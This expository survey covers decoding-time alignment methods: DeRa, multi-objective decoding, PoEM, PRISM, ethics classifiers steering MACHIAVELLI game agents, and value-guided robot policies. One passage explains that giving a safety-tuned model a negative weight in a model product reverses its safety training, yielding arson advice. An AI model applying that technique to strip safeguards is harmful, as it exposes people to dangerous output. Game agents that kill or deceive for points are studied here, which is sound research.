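The log-ratio log(q/p) equals the reward, apart from the scale β and the constant log Z. If tuning made a response three times as likely, its log-ratio is 1.1, and if tuning made it half as likely, its log-ratio is −0.7. DPO uses this equation to train q so that the log-ratios predict which responses annotators chose.

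Real training never solves the problem completely, but the log-ratio is still the reward for which q would be the perfect solution. It therefore represents what the tuned model learned, which may differ from what its developers wanted. If tuning mainly taught the model to write longer answers, the log-ratio mainly rewards length.

### Changing the strength after training

Developers usually look for a good KL penalty by training several models and comparing them. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, avoid most of this work with a method called DeRa. To find the policy that training would have produced with γ times the reward weight, raise the reward factor to the power γ and replace it with the ratio of the two models:

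p(y) · e^(γβ·r(y)) ∝ p(y) · (q(y)/p(y))^γ = p(y)^(1−γ) · q(y)^γ

The combined policy is the base policy at γ = 0 and the tuned policy at γ = 1. (Liu and colleagues write λ for the strength γ.) Suppose the base policy refuses a dangerous request 20% of the time and the tuned policy refuses it 60% of the time, so tuning has multiplied the odds of a refusal by 6. The combined policy then refuses 38% of the time at γ = ½ and 90% of the time at γ = 2, more often than either model alone.

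The formula is exact for complete responses if q is optimal. In practice, DeRa applies it to each next token by averaging the two models' raw token scores with weights 1−γ and γ. This brings back the error from rescaling at every token, so Liu and colleagues checked the results against models they retrained with the corresponding penalties.

One test rewarded a small summarisation model only for keeping its summaries between 40 and 50 tokens long. Across a range of strengths, DeRa and the retrained models received similar rewards and produced similar spreads of lengths. Summary quality fell as the length reward rose. In a more realistic test, Google's PaLM 2 judged summaries of 1,000 Reddit posts at strengths from 0.5 to 10. DeRa's results again broadly matched those from retraining, even above γ = 1, where DeRa extrapolates beyond both models. They also showed that the original penalty had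 been too strong, which the retrained models confirmed.

Very high strengths damage the text. Liu and colleagues asked Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, how to make a fake credit card. The base version gave instructions, and the tuned version warned against it. At γ = 10 the combined model still gave a warning, but its words ran together. In another example, PaLM 2 had to rewrite a list of arguments as prose without adding anything. It invented claims when γ was close to 0, did the task well at γ = 2, and at γ = 5 copied the arguments word for word with stray characters between them.

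Running two models doubles the time and memory needed to generate text. Averaging the models' weights instead of their token scores avoids this, but Liu and colleagues found that it performs worse. They also suggest using DeRa to find a promising strength and then retraining once at that strength, so that only one model has to run.

### Following the ratio alone

Even a perfectly tuned model can be more likely to give the worse of two responses. Suppose the base policy is 100 times as likely to give a stock reply as a better one, and the reward multiplies the better reply's odds by 20. The tuned model is still 5 times as likely to give the stock reply. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a bias inherited from the base policy and removes it by choosing tokens according to the ratio q/p alone.

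Used without limits, this rule produces degenerate text. A word that grammar requires may be almost certain under both models, so its ratio is close to 1, while a nonsense token whose probability rose from one in a million to one in ten thousand has a ratio of 100. Alignment-Aware Decoding therefore works in two steps:

1. Keep only the tokens whose probability under q is at least a set fraction of the top token's.
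2. Choose the token with the highest q/p among them.

For example, suppose the tuned model gives three tokens 50%, 30% and 1%, and the base policy gives them 60%, 15% and 0.01%. With the fraction set at one tenth, the first step removes the third token and the second step picks the 30% token, because tuning doubled its probability. If limited to the tokens that survive the first step, DeRa would make the same choice as γ grows without limit.

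Berdoz and colleagues tested the method with four Llama and Qwen models on six preference datasets, and it got the highest average reward in all 24 combinations. With one of the Llama models on UltraFeedback, choosing the tuned model's most likely tokens scored 0.68, best-of-2 scored 0.85 with similar generation compute, and Alignment-Aware Decoding scored 2.21. Emulated fine-tuning, an earlier method that also uses the log-ratio as a token-level reward, scored 1.04. The win rate against the tuned model was 60–63% on the HH dataset and up to 99% on Nectar. The comparison covers only reward and win rate. Because the method discards the base policy's preferences among plausible tokens, it could well lose some accuracy on tasks where those preferences were right.

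### Multiplying models adds their rewards

Suppose a developer has tuned two copies of the same base policy, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and a user wants some of each. If both are optimal for their own rewards under the same KL penalty, then q₁ ∝ p·e^(β·r₁) and q₂ ∝ p·e^(β·r₂). Raise each to a weight and multiply:

q₁^w₁ · q₂^w₂ ∝ p^(w₁+w₂) · e^(β(w₁·r₁ + w₂·r₂))

When the weights sum to 1, the right-hand side is the tilted distribution for the weighted sum of the rewards. The product is therefore the policy that training on w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ would have produced, and the same holds for any number of models. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, call this multi-objective decoding. The method picks the token with the highest weighted product at each step and requires only that the models share a tokenizer. A developer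 tunes one model per preference, and each user chooses the weights.

If the weights do not sum to 1, the product must also include the base policy raised to the power 1−w₁−w₂. The weights are only comparable if both models were trained with the same KL penalty. If the helpfulness model was trained with half the penalty of the other, its log-ratio is twice as large for the same reward, so equal weights count helpfulness double.

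The combination weights can be negative. Shi and colleagues combined two models, giving a weight of 5 to one tuned for better answers and −4 to one tuned for safer answers. The harmlessness score fell to −14.88, compared with −8.26 for the first model alone, and the combined model gave enthusiastic advice on arson. A log-ratio that rewards harmless text penalises it when its weight is negative, so anyone who can run a safety-tuned model alongside a suitable second model can reverse the safety training without changing either model's parameters.

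### When the tuned models do not reveal their rewards

Multi-objective decoding recovers each reward from a tuned model's probabilities, which is possible only if the training penalty preserved that information. A KL divergence penalty preserves it because the penalty becomes infinitely steep as a response's probability approaches zero, so the optimal tuned model never completely drops a response that the base policy could give. Shi and colleagues extend the method to other penalties with this property, such as Jensen–Shannon divergence, each with its own averaging rule.

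For penalties without the property, including total variation and chi-squared divergence, they prove that no combination method can be reliable. Whatever method a developer chooses, there are cases where it falls short of another policy by any amount one cares to name, if it sees only the base policy, the tuned models and the weights. Their example uses no penalty at all and has four possible responses:

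| Response | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 |
| B | −1 | 1 |
| C | ½ | ½ |
| D | 0 | 0 |

The model tuned on the first reward always answers A, and the one tuned on the second always answers B. When the two rewards have equal weight, the best response is C. Swapping the rewards of C and D would make D the best response but leave both tuned models' behaviour unchanged, so no method could tell from that behaviour whether C or D is best.

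Imperfect training causes a milder problem. Shi and colleagues show that if each tuned model's log-probability for every response is within L of the optimal model's, and both are within C of the base policy in KL divergence, the combined policy loses at most 2·e^C·L on the training objective. This bound is useful for short answers but too loose to guarantee much for long ones, because errors add up across tokens. An error of 0.01 nats per token comes to 5 nats over 500 tokens, which makes the bound at least 10.

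*PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) gives a guarantee that does not require optimal models. If the reward a user wants is within ε of a weighted sum of the log-ratio rewards for every response, ignoring constants, the product over whole responses loses at most 2ε. This suggests that how well each model learned its own reward matters less than whether the learned rewards can add up to the one the user wants.

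### Measured trade-offs between preferences

Rewarded soups, the usual alternative, takes less compute because it averages the tuned models' weights and runs only the resulting model, instead of running every model and multiplying their probabilities. However, the average of two networks may not behave like a compromise between them. Shi and colleagues compared the methods on Llama-2-7B models tuned for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Multi-objective decoding gave a better trade-off curve than rewarded soups for every pair of preferences, and a 12.8% higher overall reward when all three were weighted equally. Retraining for each weighting did better on the trade-off between harmlessness and humour, but took much more compute.

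They also combined three TÜLU models with different skills. The theorem does not cover this test because the models differ in size and so did not start from the same base policy. Toxicity is the only column where lower is better.

| Model, or weights on coding, safety and feedback | Reasoning | Mathematics | Toxicity | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model, 7B | 49.1 | 33.0 | 5.0 | 41.7 |
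| Safety model, 13B | 48.3 | 45.5 | 0.0 | 26.2 |
| Feedback model, 13B | 49.4 | 49.5 | 1.1 | 27.4 |
| Equal weights | 55.7 | 48.5 | 0.0 | 22.0 |
| 0.75, 0.10, 0.15 | 53.0 | 44.0 | 0.6 | 45.1 |

With most of the weight on the coding model, the combination beats each model used alone on reasoning and coding. Shi and colleagues also report a 33% improvement in mathematics over the 7B coding model, but both 13B models do better on their own. With equal weights, the combination does worse at coding than even the weakest model. A slightly wrong token can break a program, so combining the predictions of models that write differently may harm coding more than conversation.

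*PARM* replaces the separate tuned models with one reward model that takes the user's preference weights as an input. It adds a small set of trainable parameters to a language model, and some of them change with the preference weights. Training repeatedly draws random preference weights and minimises the sum of the losses for each preference, weighted by the values drawn. The reward model then guides a fixed base policy as in GenARM, which needs a separate reward model for each preference.

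The main comparison measures helpfulness against harmlessness, at 11 weightings of the two, on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Hypervolume is the area of score combinations that at least one of a method's settings matches or beats, measured from a fixed poor result. The match score is the average of the reward weighted by the user's stated preferences. In the 65B columns, the methods use guides tuned from the 7B model.

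| Method | Hypervolume, 7B | Match, 7B | Hypervolume, 65B | Match, 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 69.8 | 1.40 | – | – |
| Multi-objective decoding | 90.0 | 2.15 | 96.6 | 2.94 |
| GenARM | 99.3 | 0.80 | 114.8 | 1.81 |
| PARM | 113.4 | 2.59 | 121.7 | 3.46 |

GenARM covers more area than multi-objective decoding but has a much lower match score. Its separately trained reward models can reach good trade-offs, but a user who asks for a particular balance often gets a different one. PARM does better on both measures, which supports training on the preferences together if control over the balance matters. The size of its advantage is harder to interpret because hypervolume depends on the reference point it is measured from. The reward models that supplied the scores also come from the same research project as the training data, so they may share some of its biases.

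In a test with three preferences, a 1.1B PARM guide for Llama-2-7B-Chat reached a hypervolume of 82.1, compared with 44.4 for GenARM. It also cut the time to generate 512 tokens from 48 seconds to 39, because it replaced GenARM's three guides with one.

### How close the product comes to reinforcement learning

In theory, a product of tuned models should behave like a model trained on the combined reward. Hamidieh and colleagues tested this by running the reinforcement learning that the product is meant to replace, mostly on Qwen3-0.6B. When a user supplies a new reward rather than weights, PoEM scores a few sampled responses per prompt, subtracts each prompt's average to remove the arbitrary constant, and fits the weights by linear regression on the log-ratios. About 100 prompts were enough to fit the weights.

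The reward error in the table is the difference between the product's reward gain and the trained model's, as a share of the trained model's gain. Relative divergence is the trained model's KL divergence from the product, divided by its KL divergence from the base policy. A value below 1 means the trained model is closer to the product than to the base policy.

| Rewards and training | Combined rewards | Error, fitted weights | Error, true weights | Relative divergence |
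|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text features, reinforcement learning | 32 | 28% | 19% | 0.24 |
| Text features, DPO | 32 | 19% | 21% | 1.05 |
| Four general reward models | 8 | 5% | 8% | 0.29 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 3 | 7% | 22% | 0.58 |

The text features are properties that software can measure, such as readability and formality. All figures are medians, and the divergences are for the true weights. The fitted weights work better than the true ones on helpfulness and harmlessness, perhaps because they compensate for models that did not fully learn their rewards, but three combinations are too few to be sure.

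The DPO row shows that reward alone is a weak test of whether the product matches the trained model. The product earned nearly the same reward as the trained model but in a different way, since it was closer to that model than the base policy was in only 13 of 32 cases. In the first row, it was closer in all 32. Even there, the single tuned model with the largest weight earned about as much of the reward as the product did. For nine of those combined rewards, Hamidieh and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning with a different random seed. The product and the second run had the same median error, although the second run was closer on six of the nine.

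The product did best at matching two behaviours at once. Hamidieh and colleagues combined a model tuned for correct answers with one tuned for short answers, and tested the product on school and competition mathematics. It came within 1.3 percentage points of the trained model's accuracy and within 15 tokens of its average length, while the better single model was off by up to 10 points or 88 tokens.

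The strength often needs adjusting because weakly related log-ratios partly cancel when averaged. The average of four unrelated log-ratios of equal size is half the size of each, so the product stays too close to the base policy. Reinforcement learning that rescales its rewards avoids this. Hamidieh and colleagues correct for the shrinkage by multiplying the average log-ratio by a factor calculated from how much the models overlap. The two text-feature rows include this correction.

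The product can also change the model's behavior more than the reward requires. In a test where Qwen3-1.7B had to call software tools, the second reward gave a full point for any reasoning of up to 168 words. When this reward had a large weight, the product's reasoning was much shorter than the trained model's. Both earned the full point, so the extra shortening did not increase the reward. This is probably because reinforcement learning has little left to learn once nearly every response earns the point, while the product keeps multiplying the short-reasoning model's preferences by the weight. Reducing the overall strength brought the product closer to the trained model but lost some of the reward.

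In a small test, rescaling at every token mattered less than the theory suggests and was not what limited the method. Hamidieh and colleagues reweighted samples to approximate the exact product over whole responses, using three combinations at two strengths each. The exact product differed from the token-level version by 0.6 to 2.7 nats per 96-token response, but the reward changed by at most 0.03 standard deviations. The exact product was also further from the trained model in all six cases.

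For a reward unrelated to those the models were trained on, the product works only if the models can already shift responses in the right direction. Before generating anything, PoEM checks how well the log-ratios predict the new reward on held-out prompts. Among the text features trained with reinforcement learning, the product recovered a median of 55% of the trained model's gain when the prediction was good and 22% when it was poor. Increasing the strength did not close this gap. The check can miss a rare way of exploiting the reward if it never appears in the sampled responses.

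Every model in the product has to run for each token. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that this computation matters more for a deployed system than for a preview of what training would do. The method is therefore most attractive for testing rewards before a full training run.

Image generators can be combined in a similar way. A diffusion model turns noise into a picture over many steps by predicting the clean image at each one, and a weighted average of several tuned models' predictions approximates the product of the models. *Diffusion Blend* (2025) uses this to let a user set both the balance between rewards and the strength of the KL penalty when generating an image. Hamidieh and colleagues reconstructed each of 13 tuned versions of Stable Diffusion from the other 12, and recovered more than half of the reward gain for nine of them. However, they used only three prompts and fitted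 the weights to the model they were reconstructing, so the result shows that the other models could imitate it, but not that anyone could have found the right weights in advance.

### When a weighted sum neglects one preference

A weighted sum lets a high score on one preference make up for a very low score on another. Suppose a base policy is equally likely to give three responses. The first scores 10 on helpfulness and 0 on harmlessness, the second scores 0 and 10, and the third scores 4 on both. With equal weights, the totals are 5, 5 and 4. At β = 1, the product gives the first two responses 42% each, so 84% of responses score 0 on one preference. The average scores still look balanced, at 4.8 on both. Changing the weights can't make the third response the most likely, because its total stays at 4 while at least one of the other two always totals 5 or more.

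One remedy is to maximise the average score of the worst-served preference. With a KL penalty, the best policy is still a weighted product, with weights chosen to help that preference. In the example those weights are equal, so the policy stays the same. Because the rule applies only to average scores, choosing between two extremes by coin toss satisfies it.

Avoiding individual responses that fail one preference requires a different reward, such as the lower of a response's two scores. The third response then has a reward of 4 and the others 0, and its probability rises to 96%, but the average scores fall from 4.8 to 4.0. A hard threshold, such as at least 3 on both preferences, would exclude the extremes but leave no response to give when none passes. Shi and colleagues also describe their method as choosing a likely response above a reward threshold, but their threshold applies to the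 weighted sum, so it does not guarantee a minimum score on any single preference.

Taking the minimum of several preference scores, or applying a threshold to them, requires scores that are comparable across preferences. Adding 5 to every harmlessness score leaves a weighted product unchanged but can change which preference has the lower score. Log-ratios contain an unknown constant of this kind, so a developer cannot simply take the lower of two.

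Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, build a softer version of this protection into training. Their method, PRISM, trains one policy for each reward and one negative policy that imitates responses that fail on any of the rewards. At inference time it multiplies the reward policies, each raised to its weight, and divides by a power of the negative policy. All the policies share one network and differ only in a short learned prefix, so they can run in a single batch.

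To train the negative policy, PRISM compares each response's rewards with those of other responses to the same prompt, which puts the rewards on a common scale. It then converts them to values between 0 and 1 and takes their geometric mean. A response with values of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.3, while one with two values of 0.5 scores 0.5. An ordinary average would give both responses 0.5. The negative policy learns to produce responses with a low geometric mean.

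On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, PRISM scored higher on both usefulness and harmlessness than three methods that merge the rewards before training. On the Alpaca test set, it scored 3.17 on usefulness and 3.65 on harmlessness, compared with 3.03 and 3.49 for the best of those methods. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the gains were only 0.07 and 0.02. These scores are averages, so they cannot show whether fewer individual responses failed one of the preferences.

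The science tests come closer to measuring that, because Liang and colleagues report the share of answers that are both correct and in the required format. With DeepSeek-R1-1.5B on GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, PRISM reached 28.4%, compared with 9.6% for the best alternative. Most of the gain came from formatting, since accuracy was only about two points higher. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the share was 28.6%, compared with 27.5%.

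Only the tool-use experiments isolate the effect of the negative policy. Removing it lowered accuracy on the stricter of two measures from 36.2% to 34.8%. Training it on the ordinary average of the rewards lowered accuracy to 33.9%, which suggests that the emphasis on the worst reward helps. But these differences are small, and Liang and colleagues report no error margins for this ablation.

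## Game-playing agents steered by ethics classifiers

In a game, each choice affects which choices come next, so a flaw in how a system combines two policies can affect the rest of the game. Researchers have studied this in text adventures, where classifiers that detect killing, lying and other wrongdoing steer agents trained only to win points. They call the technique policy shaping, a name that now covers both products and mixtures of policies.

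### The original rule was a product

The name comes from Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, who had a simulated teacher label a learning agent's actions "right" or "wrong". Earlier methods converted such labels into extra reward, but this one treats them as evidence about which action is best. Let Δ(a) be the number of "right" labels for action a minus the number of "wrong" ones, and let C be the probability that a label is correct. If exactly one action is best, the labels give each action the probability

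π_F(a) ∝ C^Δ(a) · (1−C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions)

The agent then multiplies this feedback policy by the policy π_R that it has learned from experience:

π(a) ∝ π_R(a) · π_F(a)

Dividing π_F by a factor that all actions share leaves (C/(1−C))^Δ(a), so the rule is a tempered product with α = 1, a reward of Δ(a) and β = log(C/(1−C)). If 80% of labels are correct (C = 0.8), each extra "right" multiplies an action's odds by 4. At 55% the multiplier is only 1.2, and at 50% the labels have no effect. The teacher's reliability therefore determines the strength of the steering, but a developer still has to estimate that reliability.

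Mujtaba and colleagues cite this work for "policy interpolation", meaning a weighted mixture, but the original rule multiplies the two policies. *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language* (2017) also multiplies them. *Transferring Multiple Policies to Hotstart Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls the product "Policy Intersection" and the sum "Policy Union".

The closest thing to a mixture in the 2013 experiments is a rival method called Control Sharing, which at each choice either takes the action with the best feedback or follows the agent's own policy. On a scale where an unaided learner scores 0 and the maximum is 1, the product scored 0.77 in a small Pac-Man game with perfect feedback on every action, and Control Sharing scored 0.34. When the teacher commented on only a tenth of the actions, the product scored −0.01 and Control Sharing scored −2.87. Control Sharing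 followed a preset schedule that gave sparse feedback too much control, so these results don't isolate the difference between products and mixtures.

### An artificial conscience

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, replaced the teacher with a language model trained to recognise immoral acts. Their agent estimates the future points Q(a) each action will earn, and the "artificial conscience" subtracts a penalty γ from every action whose immorality score exceeds a threshold. If the agent chooses by softmax, subtracting γ multiplies the action's odds by e^(−γ), so this method too combines the policy and the classifier as a product. They set γ to 10, which divides the odds by about 22,000, effectively banning the action.

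They applied the conscience during training in 25 text adventures and measured immorality by rating the severity of each immoral act from 1 to 3 and adding up the ratings. The average per game fell 39%, from 3.13 to 1.90 (the paper's text gives 64%, which does not match its table). The share of the game that the agent completed hardly changed, at 3.68% without the conscience and 3.64% with it.

The agents complete less than 4% of a game, so they seldom reach the points where ethics and progress conflict, which may be why steering appears not to reduce their performance. Human experts who finished the games scored 14.12 on immorality, and 17.2% of the actions that earned them points were immoral. A more capable agent might therefore lose more performance when steered by the same classifier.

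When Hendrycks and colleagues replaced the thresholded penalty with one proportional to the immorality score, immorality rose to 2.42 and completion fell to 3.08%. They attribute this to noise in the language model's scores, which the threshold removes.

### The MACHIAVELLI experiment

Mujtaba and colleagues steered the agent at inference time rather than during training, and combined the policy and the classifier as a mixture rather than a product. They tested this on MACHIAVELLI, which contains more than 572,000 scenes, with labels for thirteen kinds of ethical violation, four kinds of power and harm to other characters' well-being. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) explains that a given choice in a given scene always leads to the same next scene. An agent can therefore learn a sequence of choices that reliably earns points.

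Mujtaba and colleagues chose ten of the benchmark's 30 test games, including *Battlemage* and *Undercover Agent*, for their good coverage of the ten most common violations. They trained a separate base agent on each game for 50,000 steps. Each base agent was therefore tested on the game it had trained on, while the classifiers had been trained on other games.

Each classifier is a copy of ModernBERT, a compact language model, that reads a scene and one of the available choices and predicts whether a single attribute, such as killing, is present. The classifiers catch 89.6% of real cases on average (their recall), but they also raise many false alarms. Their average F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, is only 24.4%. For killing, a recall of 94.2% and an F1 score of 20.3% imply that about one alarm in nine is correct. Mujtaba and colleagues accept the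 false alarms because missing a violation seems worse to them than being too cautious, but needless caution can still lose the agent points.

To steer away from an attribute, the method reverses the sign of the classifier's raw scores and applies a softmax, which gives a preference policy q. The agent then samples from a mixture of q and the base policy, with mixture weight w (α in the paper). Suppose the base policy gives a violent choice a probability of 80% and two peaceful ones 10% each, and the classifier scores them 2, 0 and 0. Then q gives the violent choice 6%, and an equal mixture still takes it 43% of the time.

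The table shows averages over ten playthroughs per agent. Points are a percentage of those available, and the other scores are relative to random play, which scores 100. The oracle uses the true labels. For the mixtures and the oracle, the last two columns average over agents that each target a different attribute.

| Agent | Points | Violations | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.98 | 100 | 100 |
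| Base agent | 29.67 | 162.05 | 163.67 |
| Mixture, w = 0.2 | 19.2 | 106.0 | 103.1 |
| Mixture, w = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100.1 | 96.4 |
| Mixture, w = 0.8 | 13.0 | 96.4 | 89.9 |
| Mixture, w = 1 | 11.9 | 94.7 | 87.9 |
| Trained conscience | 27.65 | 105.70 | 106.31 |
| Llama 2 7B | 12.84 | 103.58 | 100.96 |
| Llama 2 7B with ethical prompt | 12.39 | 96.98 | 99.35 |
| Oracle | 13.1 | 82.3 | 89.4 |

Pan and colleagues (2023), who built the benchmark, also developed the trained conscience. It works like the Jiminy Cricket version but with much smaller penalties of 1 or 2 for each kind of harm. Under a softmax, a flag would therefore multiply an action's odds by 0.37 or 0.14.

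### Is the alignment superior?

Mujtaba and colleagues claim "superior alignment" over earlier methods, including the trained conscience. The table supports this by a small margin on violations alone, where the equal mixture reduces the base agent's score by 62 points, compared with 56 for the conscience. But the mixture also loses 47% of the base agent's game points, compared with 7% for the conscience.

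The mixture compares even less favourably at w = 0.2, where it has practically the same violation score as the conscience agent but earns 19.2 points instead of 27.65. Steering the conscience agent with the classifiers at w = 0.2 lowers its violation score only from 105.7 to 104.0, and its points fall from 27.65 to 18.3. The trained conscience is clearly the better choice for someone who cares about both points and total violations and has the resources to train an agent for each game.

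A developer can add the classifiers without retraining the agent and reuse them in new games. The language-model agents also need no training on the game, but they earn barely more than random play. Llama 2 7B dates from 2023, so its results are weak evidence of what current language models would do.

A further problem is that the equal mixture has the same violation score as random play. The base agent commits many violations because it has learned that they earn points, so anything that disrupts its play should reduce them, even something with no ethical content. An agent that mixed the base policy with random choices would have been a useful control.

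The same mixture weight can also steer an agent towards more violations of a chosen kind, which provides a similar control. At w = 0.2, the base agent's total violation score fell from 162 to 107.8 when it was steered towards the chosen violations, and to 106.0 when it was steered away from them. Nearly all of the drop at this weight must therefore come from disrupting the agent's play. The direction of steering matters more at w = 0.8, where the gap between the two versions is 13 points.

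Much of the lost score is probably due to the preference policy not taking points into account. Very few choices in these games involve killing. A killing classifier gives no useful guidance in the other scenes, but the mixture still uses it for a share w of the choices. Its ranking of harmless actions then depends on small differences between low scores, much like the noise that Hendrycks and colleagues removed with a threshold. At w = 1, the agents score 11.9 points, which matches random play within the margin of error. A product with a threshold would leave the base policy unchanged whenever the classifier flagged nothing.

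Multiplication alone may not explain the conscience's better result, though, because the conscience acted during training, when its agent could learn other routes to the same points. A fair test of the two rules would apply the conscience's penalties to the ordinary base agent at inference time, using the same classifiers as the mixture.

### Targeting one violation may encourage another

The total violation score understates what the classifiers can do, because each mixture agent tries to avoid only one attribute. On its own target, it does much better:

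| Target | Base agent | Mixture, w = 0.5 | Mixture, w = 1 | Trained conscience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | 162.21 | 100.97 | 50.41 | 102.31 |
| Deception | 141.78 | 78.91 | 64.56 | 98.38 |
| Intending harm | 171.50 | 75.32 | 47.10 | 113.78 |
| Unfairness | 171.73 | 99.92 | 89.85 | 120.55 |

At w = 0.5, the mixture does clearly better than the conscience on deception and intending harm. Disruption alone cannot explain this, since both scores are well below those of random play. On killing, the mixture is no better than the conscience until the weight is much higher. The score of 50.41 is a large reduction, but the agent that achieved it ignores points altogether. The unfairness score is barely better than that of random play even at w = 1, probably because the unfairness classifier is right only 67% of the time.

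The scores behind these averages also vary widely between games. The base agent's killing score averages 162 with a standard deviation of 190 across the ten games, so a few violent games must account for much of it. Mujtaba and colleagues found statistically significant reductions for most attributes, but not for stealing, spying, trespassing or the pursuit of money.

The researchers calculated rank correlations between attributes to see how steering one affects the others. A rank correlation measures whether two scores tend to rise and fall together. Killing, physical harm, non-physical harm, stealing and power-seeking were positively correlated, so an agent that avoids one will often avoid the others. Killing and physical harm had to be closely related because the benchmark's definition of physical harm includes killing.

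Deception and spying, however, were negatively correlated with killing and physical harm. Mujtaba and colleagues suggest that this reflects how the games are written. A scene may let the player get past a guard by killing him or by lying to him, so an agent that avoids killing will lie more often. Most people would prefer the lie to the killing, but a count of violations weights them equally and would show no improvement.

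Targeting several attributes at once could prevent such substitutions, but the method then splits the weight equally among the classifiers. With two targets and w = 0.5, each classifier has a weight of only 0.25. Pairs drawn from deception, physical harm and non-physical harm gave an average of 14.1 points and a total violation score of 96.8. Equal weights also prevent a developer from treating killing as more serious than lying. Even perfect labels would not remove every violation, because some scenes offer only harmful choices and others require a violation to make progress. The oracle that targets killing still has a killing score of 30.39.

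### How small mixture weights compound

The mixture guarantees a minimum expected reward only for a single choice, and this guarantee weakens quickly over a game. The base policy makes all T choices in a game with probability (1−w)^T, which is about 12% for w = 0.1 and T = 20.

When the base policy makes every choice, the game goes exactly as it would have gone without steering. The expected total reward over the game therefore satisfies

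E_π[total reward] ≥ (1−w)^T · E_p[total reward]

provided that rewards are never negative. The worst case occurs when a single wrong turn loses everything, for instance if the agent must follow one exact route to a treasure. To guarantee 90% of the reward over 20 choices, w would have to be about 0.005. Many games are more forgiving than this, and the preference policy will sometimes pick the action that the base policy would have chosen anyway.

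Switching between policies during a MACHIAVELLI game seems to lower the agent's score. If the agent tossed the coin once at the start and used one policy for the whole game, w = 0.2 would give an average of 26.1 points and a violation score of 148.6, since both would be weighted averages of the scores at w = 0 and w = 1. With a new toss at every choice, the measured figures are 19.2 and 106.0. One likely reason is that a single detour takes the base agent off the route it learned and into scenes where it has little experience.

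The softmax may also contribute. If the base agent's estimates for several actions are close, a softmax gives the weaker ones a substantial chance of being chosen even before any mixing. Running the agent at w = 0 with the same sampling procedure would show how much of the loss comes from the softmax and how much from the classifiers.

Repeated opportunities to break a ban also make a mixture even worse at enforcing it. If the base policy always kills when it has the opportunity and the preference policy never does, an equal mixture has a 3% chance of killing nobody over five opportunities. A product that nearly rules out killing would very probably kill nobody over the same five, if the classifier recognises each one.

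### Later tests of product rules

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) describe an agent that subtracts a weighted penalty from each action's utility and adjusts the weight as violations occur. They report that on MACHIAVELLI the agent commits substantially fewer violations with little loss of reward.

*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a product to agents that manage resources, to share rewards fairly, for example between a population of sea otters and the abalone that the otters eat. It measures fairness by sorting the reward totals from lowest to highest and adding them up, with the most weight on the lowest. With weights of 2 and 1, totals of 2 and 10 give a score of 14. Adding 1 to the smaller total raises the score to 16, while adding 1 to the larger raises it only to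 15.

The fairest action therefore depends on what has already happened. If the totals had been reversed, the agent should have made the opposite choice in the same situation. To account for this, Siddique and colleagues train a value function that takes the running totals as input and predicts how much fairness each action will eventually add if the agent then follows the base policy. The value function has an advantage over the MACHIAVELLI classifiers, which evaluate one choice at a time and cannot detect that a harmless action will lead to a scene where every option is harmful.

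In theory, their rule is the tilted distribution for a single choice, with the value function as the reward. In practice, they rescale the value function's scores in every situation to have a variance of 1 across actions. This makes the steering strength easier to set, but it also enlarges trivial differences, so the rule steers just as strongly when all the actions are about equally fair.

In the otter and abalone game, the steered agents kept the two populations more even than any other agents did, including those trained for fairness, and their total reward remained competitive. The results are less convincing in a harvesting game with four crops. Steering an agent trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, raised its total reward from 700 to 804, which suggests that the base agent had not learned to play very well. One crop still supplied 90% of the reward, and the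 return from the least-harvested crop rose only from 0.01 to 0.03. An agent trained for fairness from the start earned 52 from its least-harvested crop, but only 483 in total.

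## Robot policies steered at run time

Only some steering methods work on robots, because a robot chooses from a continuous range of movements, often several times a second, and each movement changes the situation it faces next. In a text adventure, by contrast, the agent has a handful of choices and the game pauses while it decides.

*RoboMonkey* (Kwok, Agia and colleagues, 2025) steers a robot arm whose actions consist of seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation, and one for whether it is open or closed. A system can draw a few actions from the base policy and compare them, or push a single action in a direction that should raise the reward, because it can't list every combination and multiply two probabilities for each.

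Most of the policies in this section were trained to imitate recorded demonstrations, so they are trained only on the kinds of situation those demonstrations contain. If steering moves the arm a few centimetres off its usual path, the camera images look less like the training images, the policy's next action gets worse, and the arm drifts further. Roboticists call this mismatch with the training data "distribution shift". If an arm has a 1% chance at each step of leaving the situations covered by its training and can't recover, it has only a 13% chance of staying within them for 200 steps. A language model's errors can also compound, but a system can discard a bad draft, while a robot can't undo a physical mistake such as spilling a drink.

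Many recent experiments steer vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output motor commands. The largest have billions of parameters, so computing a single action can already take much of the available time.

### Re-ranking actions with a value function

Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Your Generalists*, introduced value-guided policy steering (V-GPS). At every step, the system

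1. draws K actions from the base policy,
2. scores each one with a value function Q, and
3. picks action i with probability proportional to e^(Q_i/T), where T is a temperature.

This is soft best-of-N with a reward weight of 1/T, repeated at every step.

Nakamoto and colleagues trained the value function on about 175,000 recorded demonstrations. They gave the last three steps of each recording a reward of 0 and every earlier step a reward of −1, and discounted future rewards by 2% per step. An action that leads to success after 10 more steps then has a value of about −9.1, compared with −16.6 for one that takes 20, so actions that finish the task sooner get higher values. The training method, Cal-QL, also lowers the values of actions missing from the recordings, because a value function can easily overestimate them.

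They tested V-GPS on a real WidowX arm with Octo-small-1.5, a small open policy. Each figure is the success rate over 20 trials.

| Task | Base policy | With V-GPS |
|---|---|---|
| Pepper in pot | 15% | 35% |
| Sweet potato on cloth | 30% | 35% |
| Mushroom on cloth | 35% | 70% |
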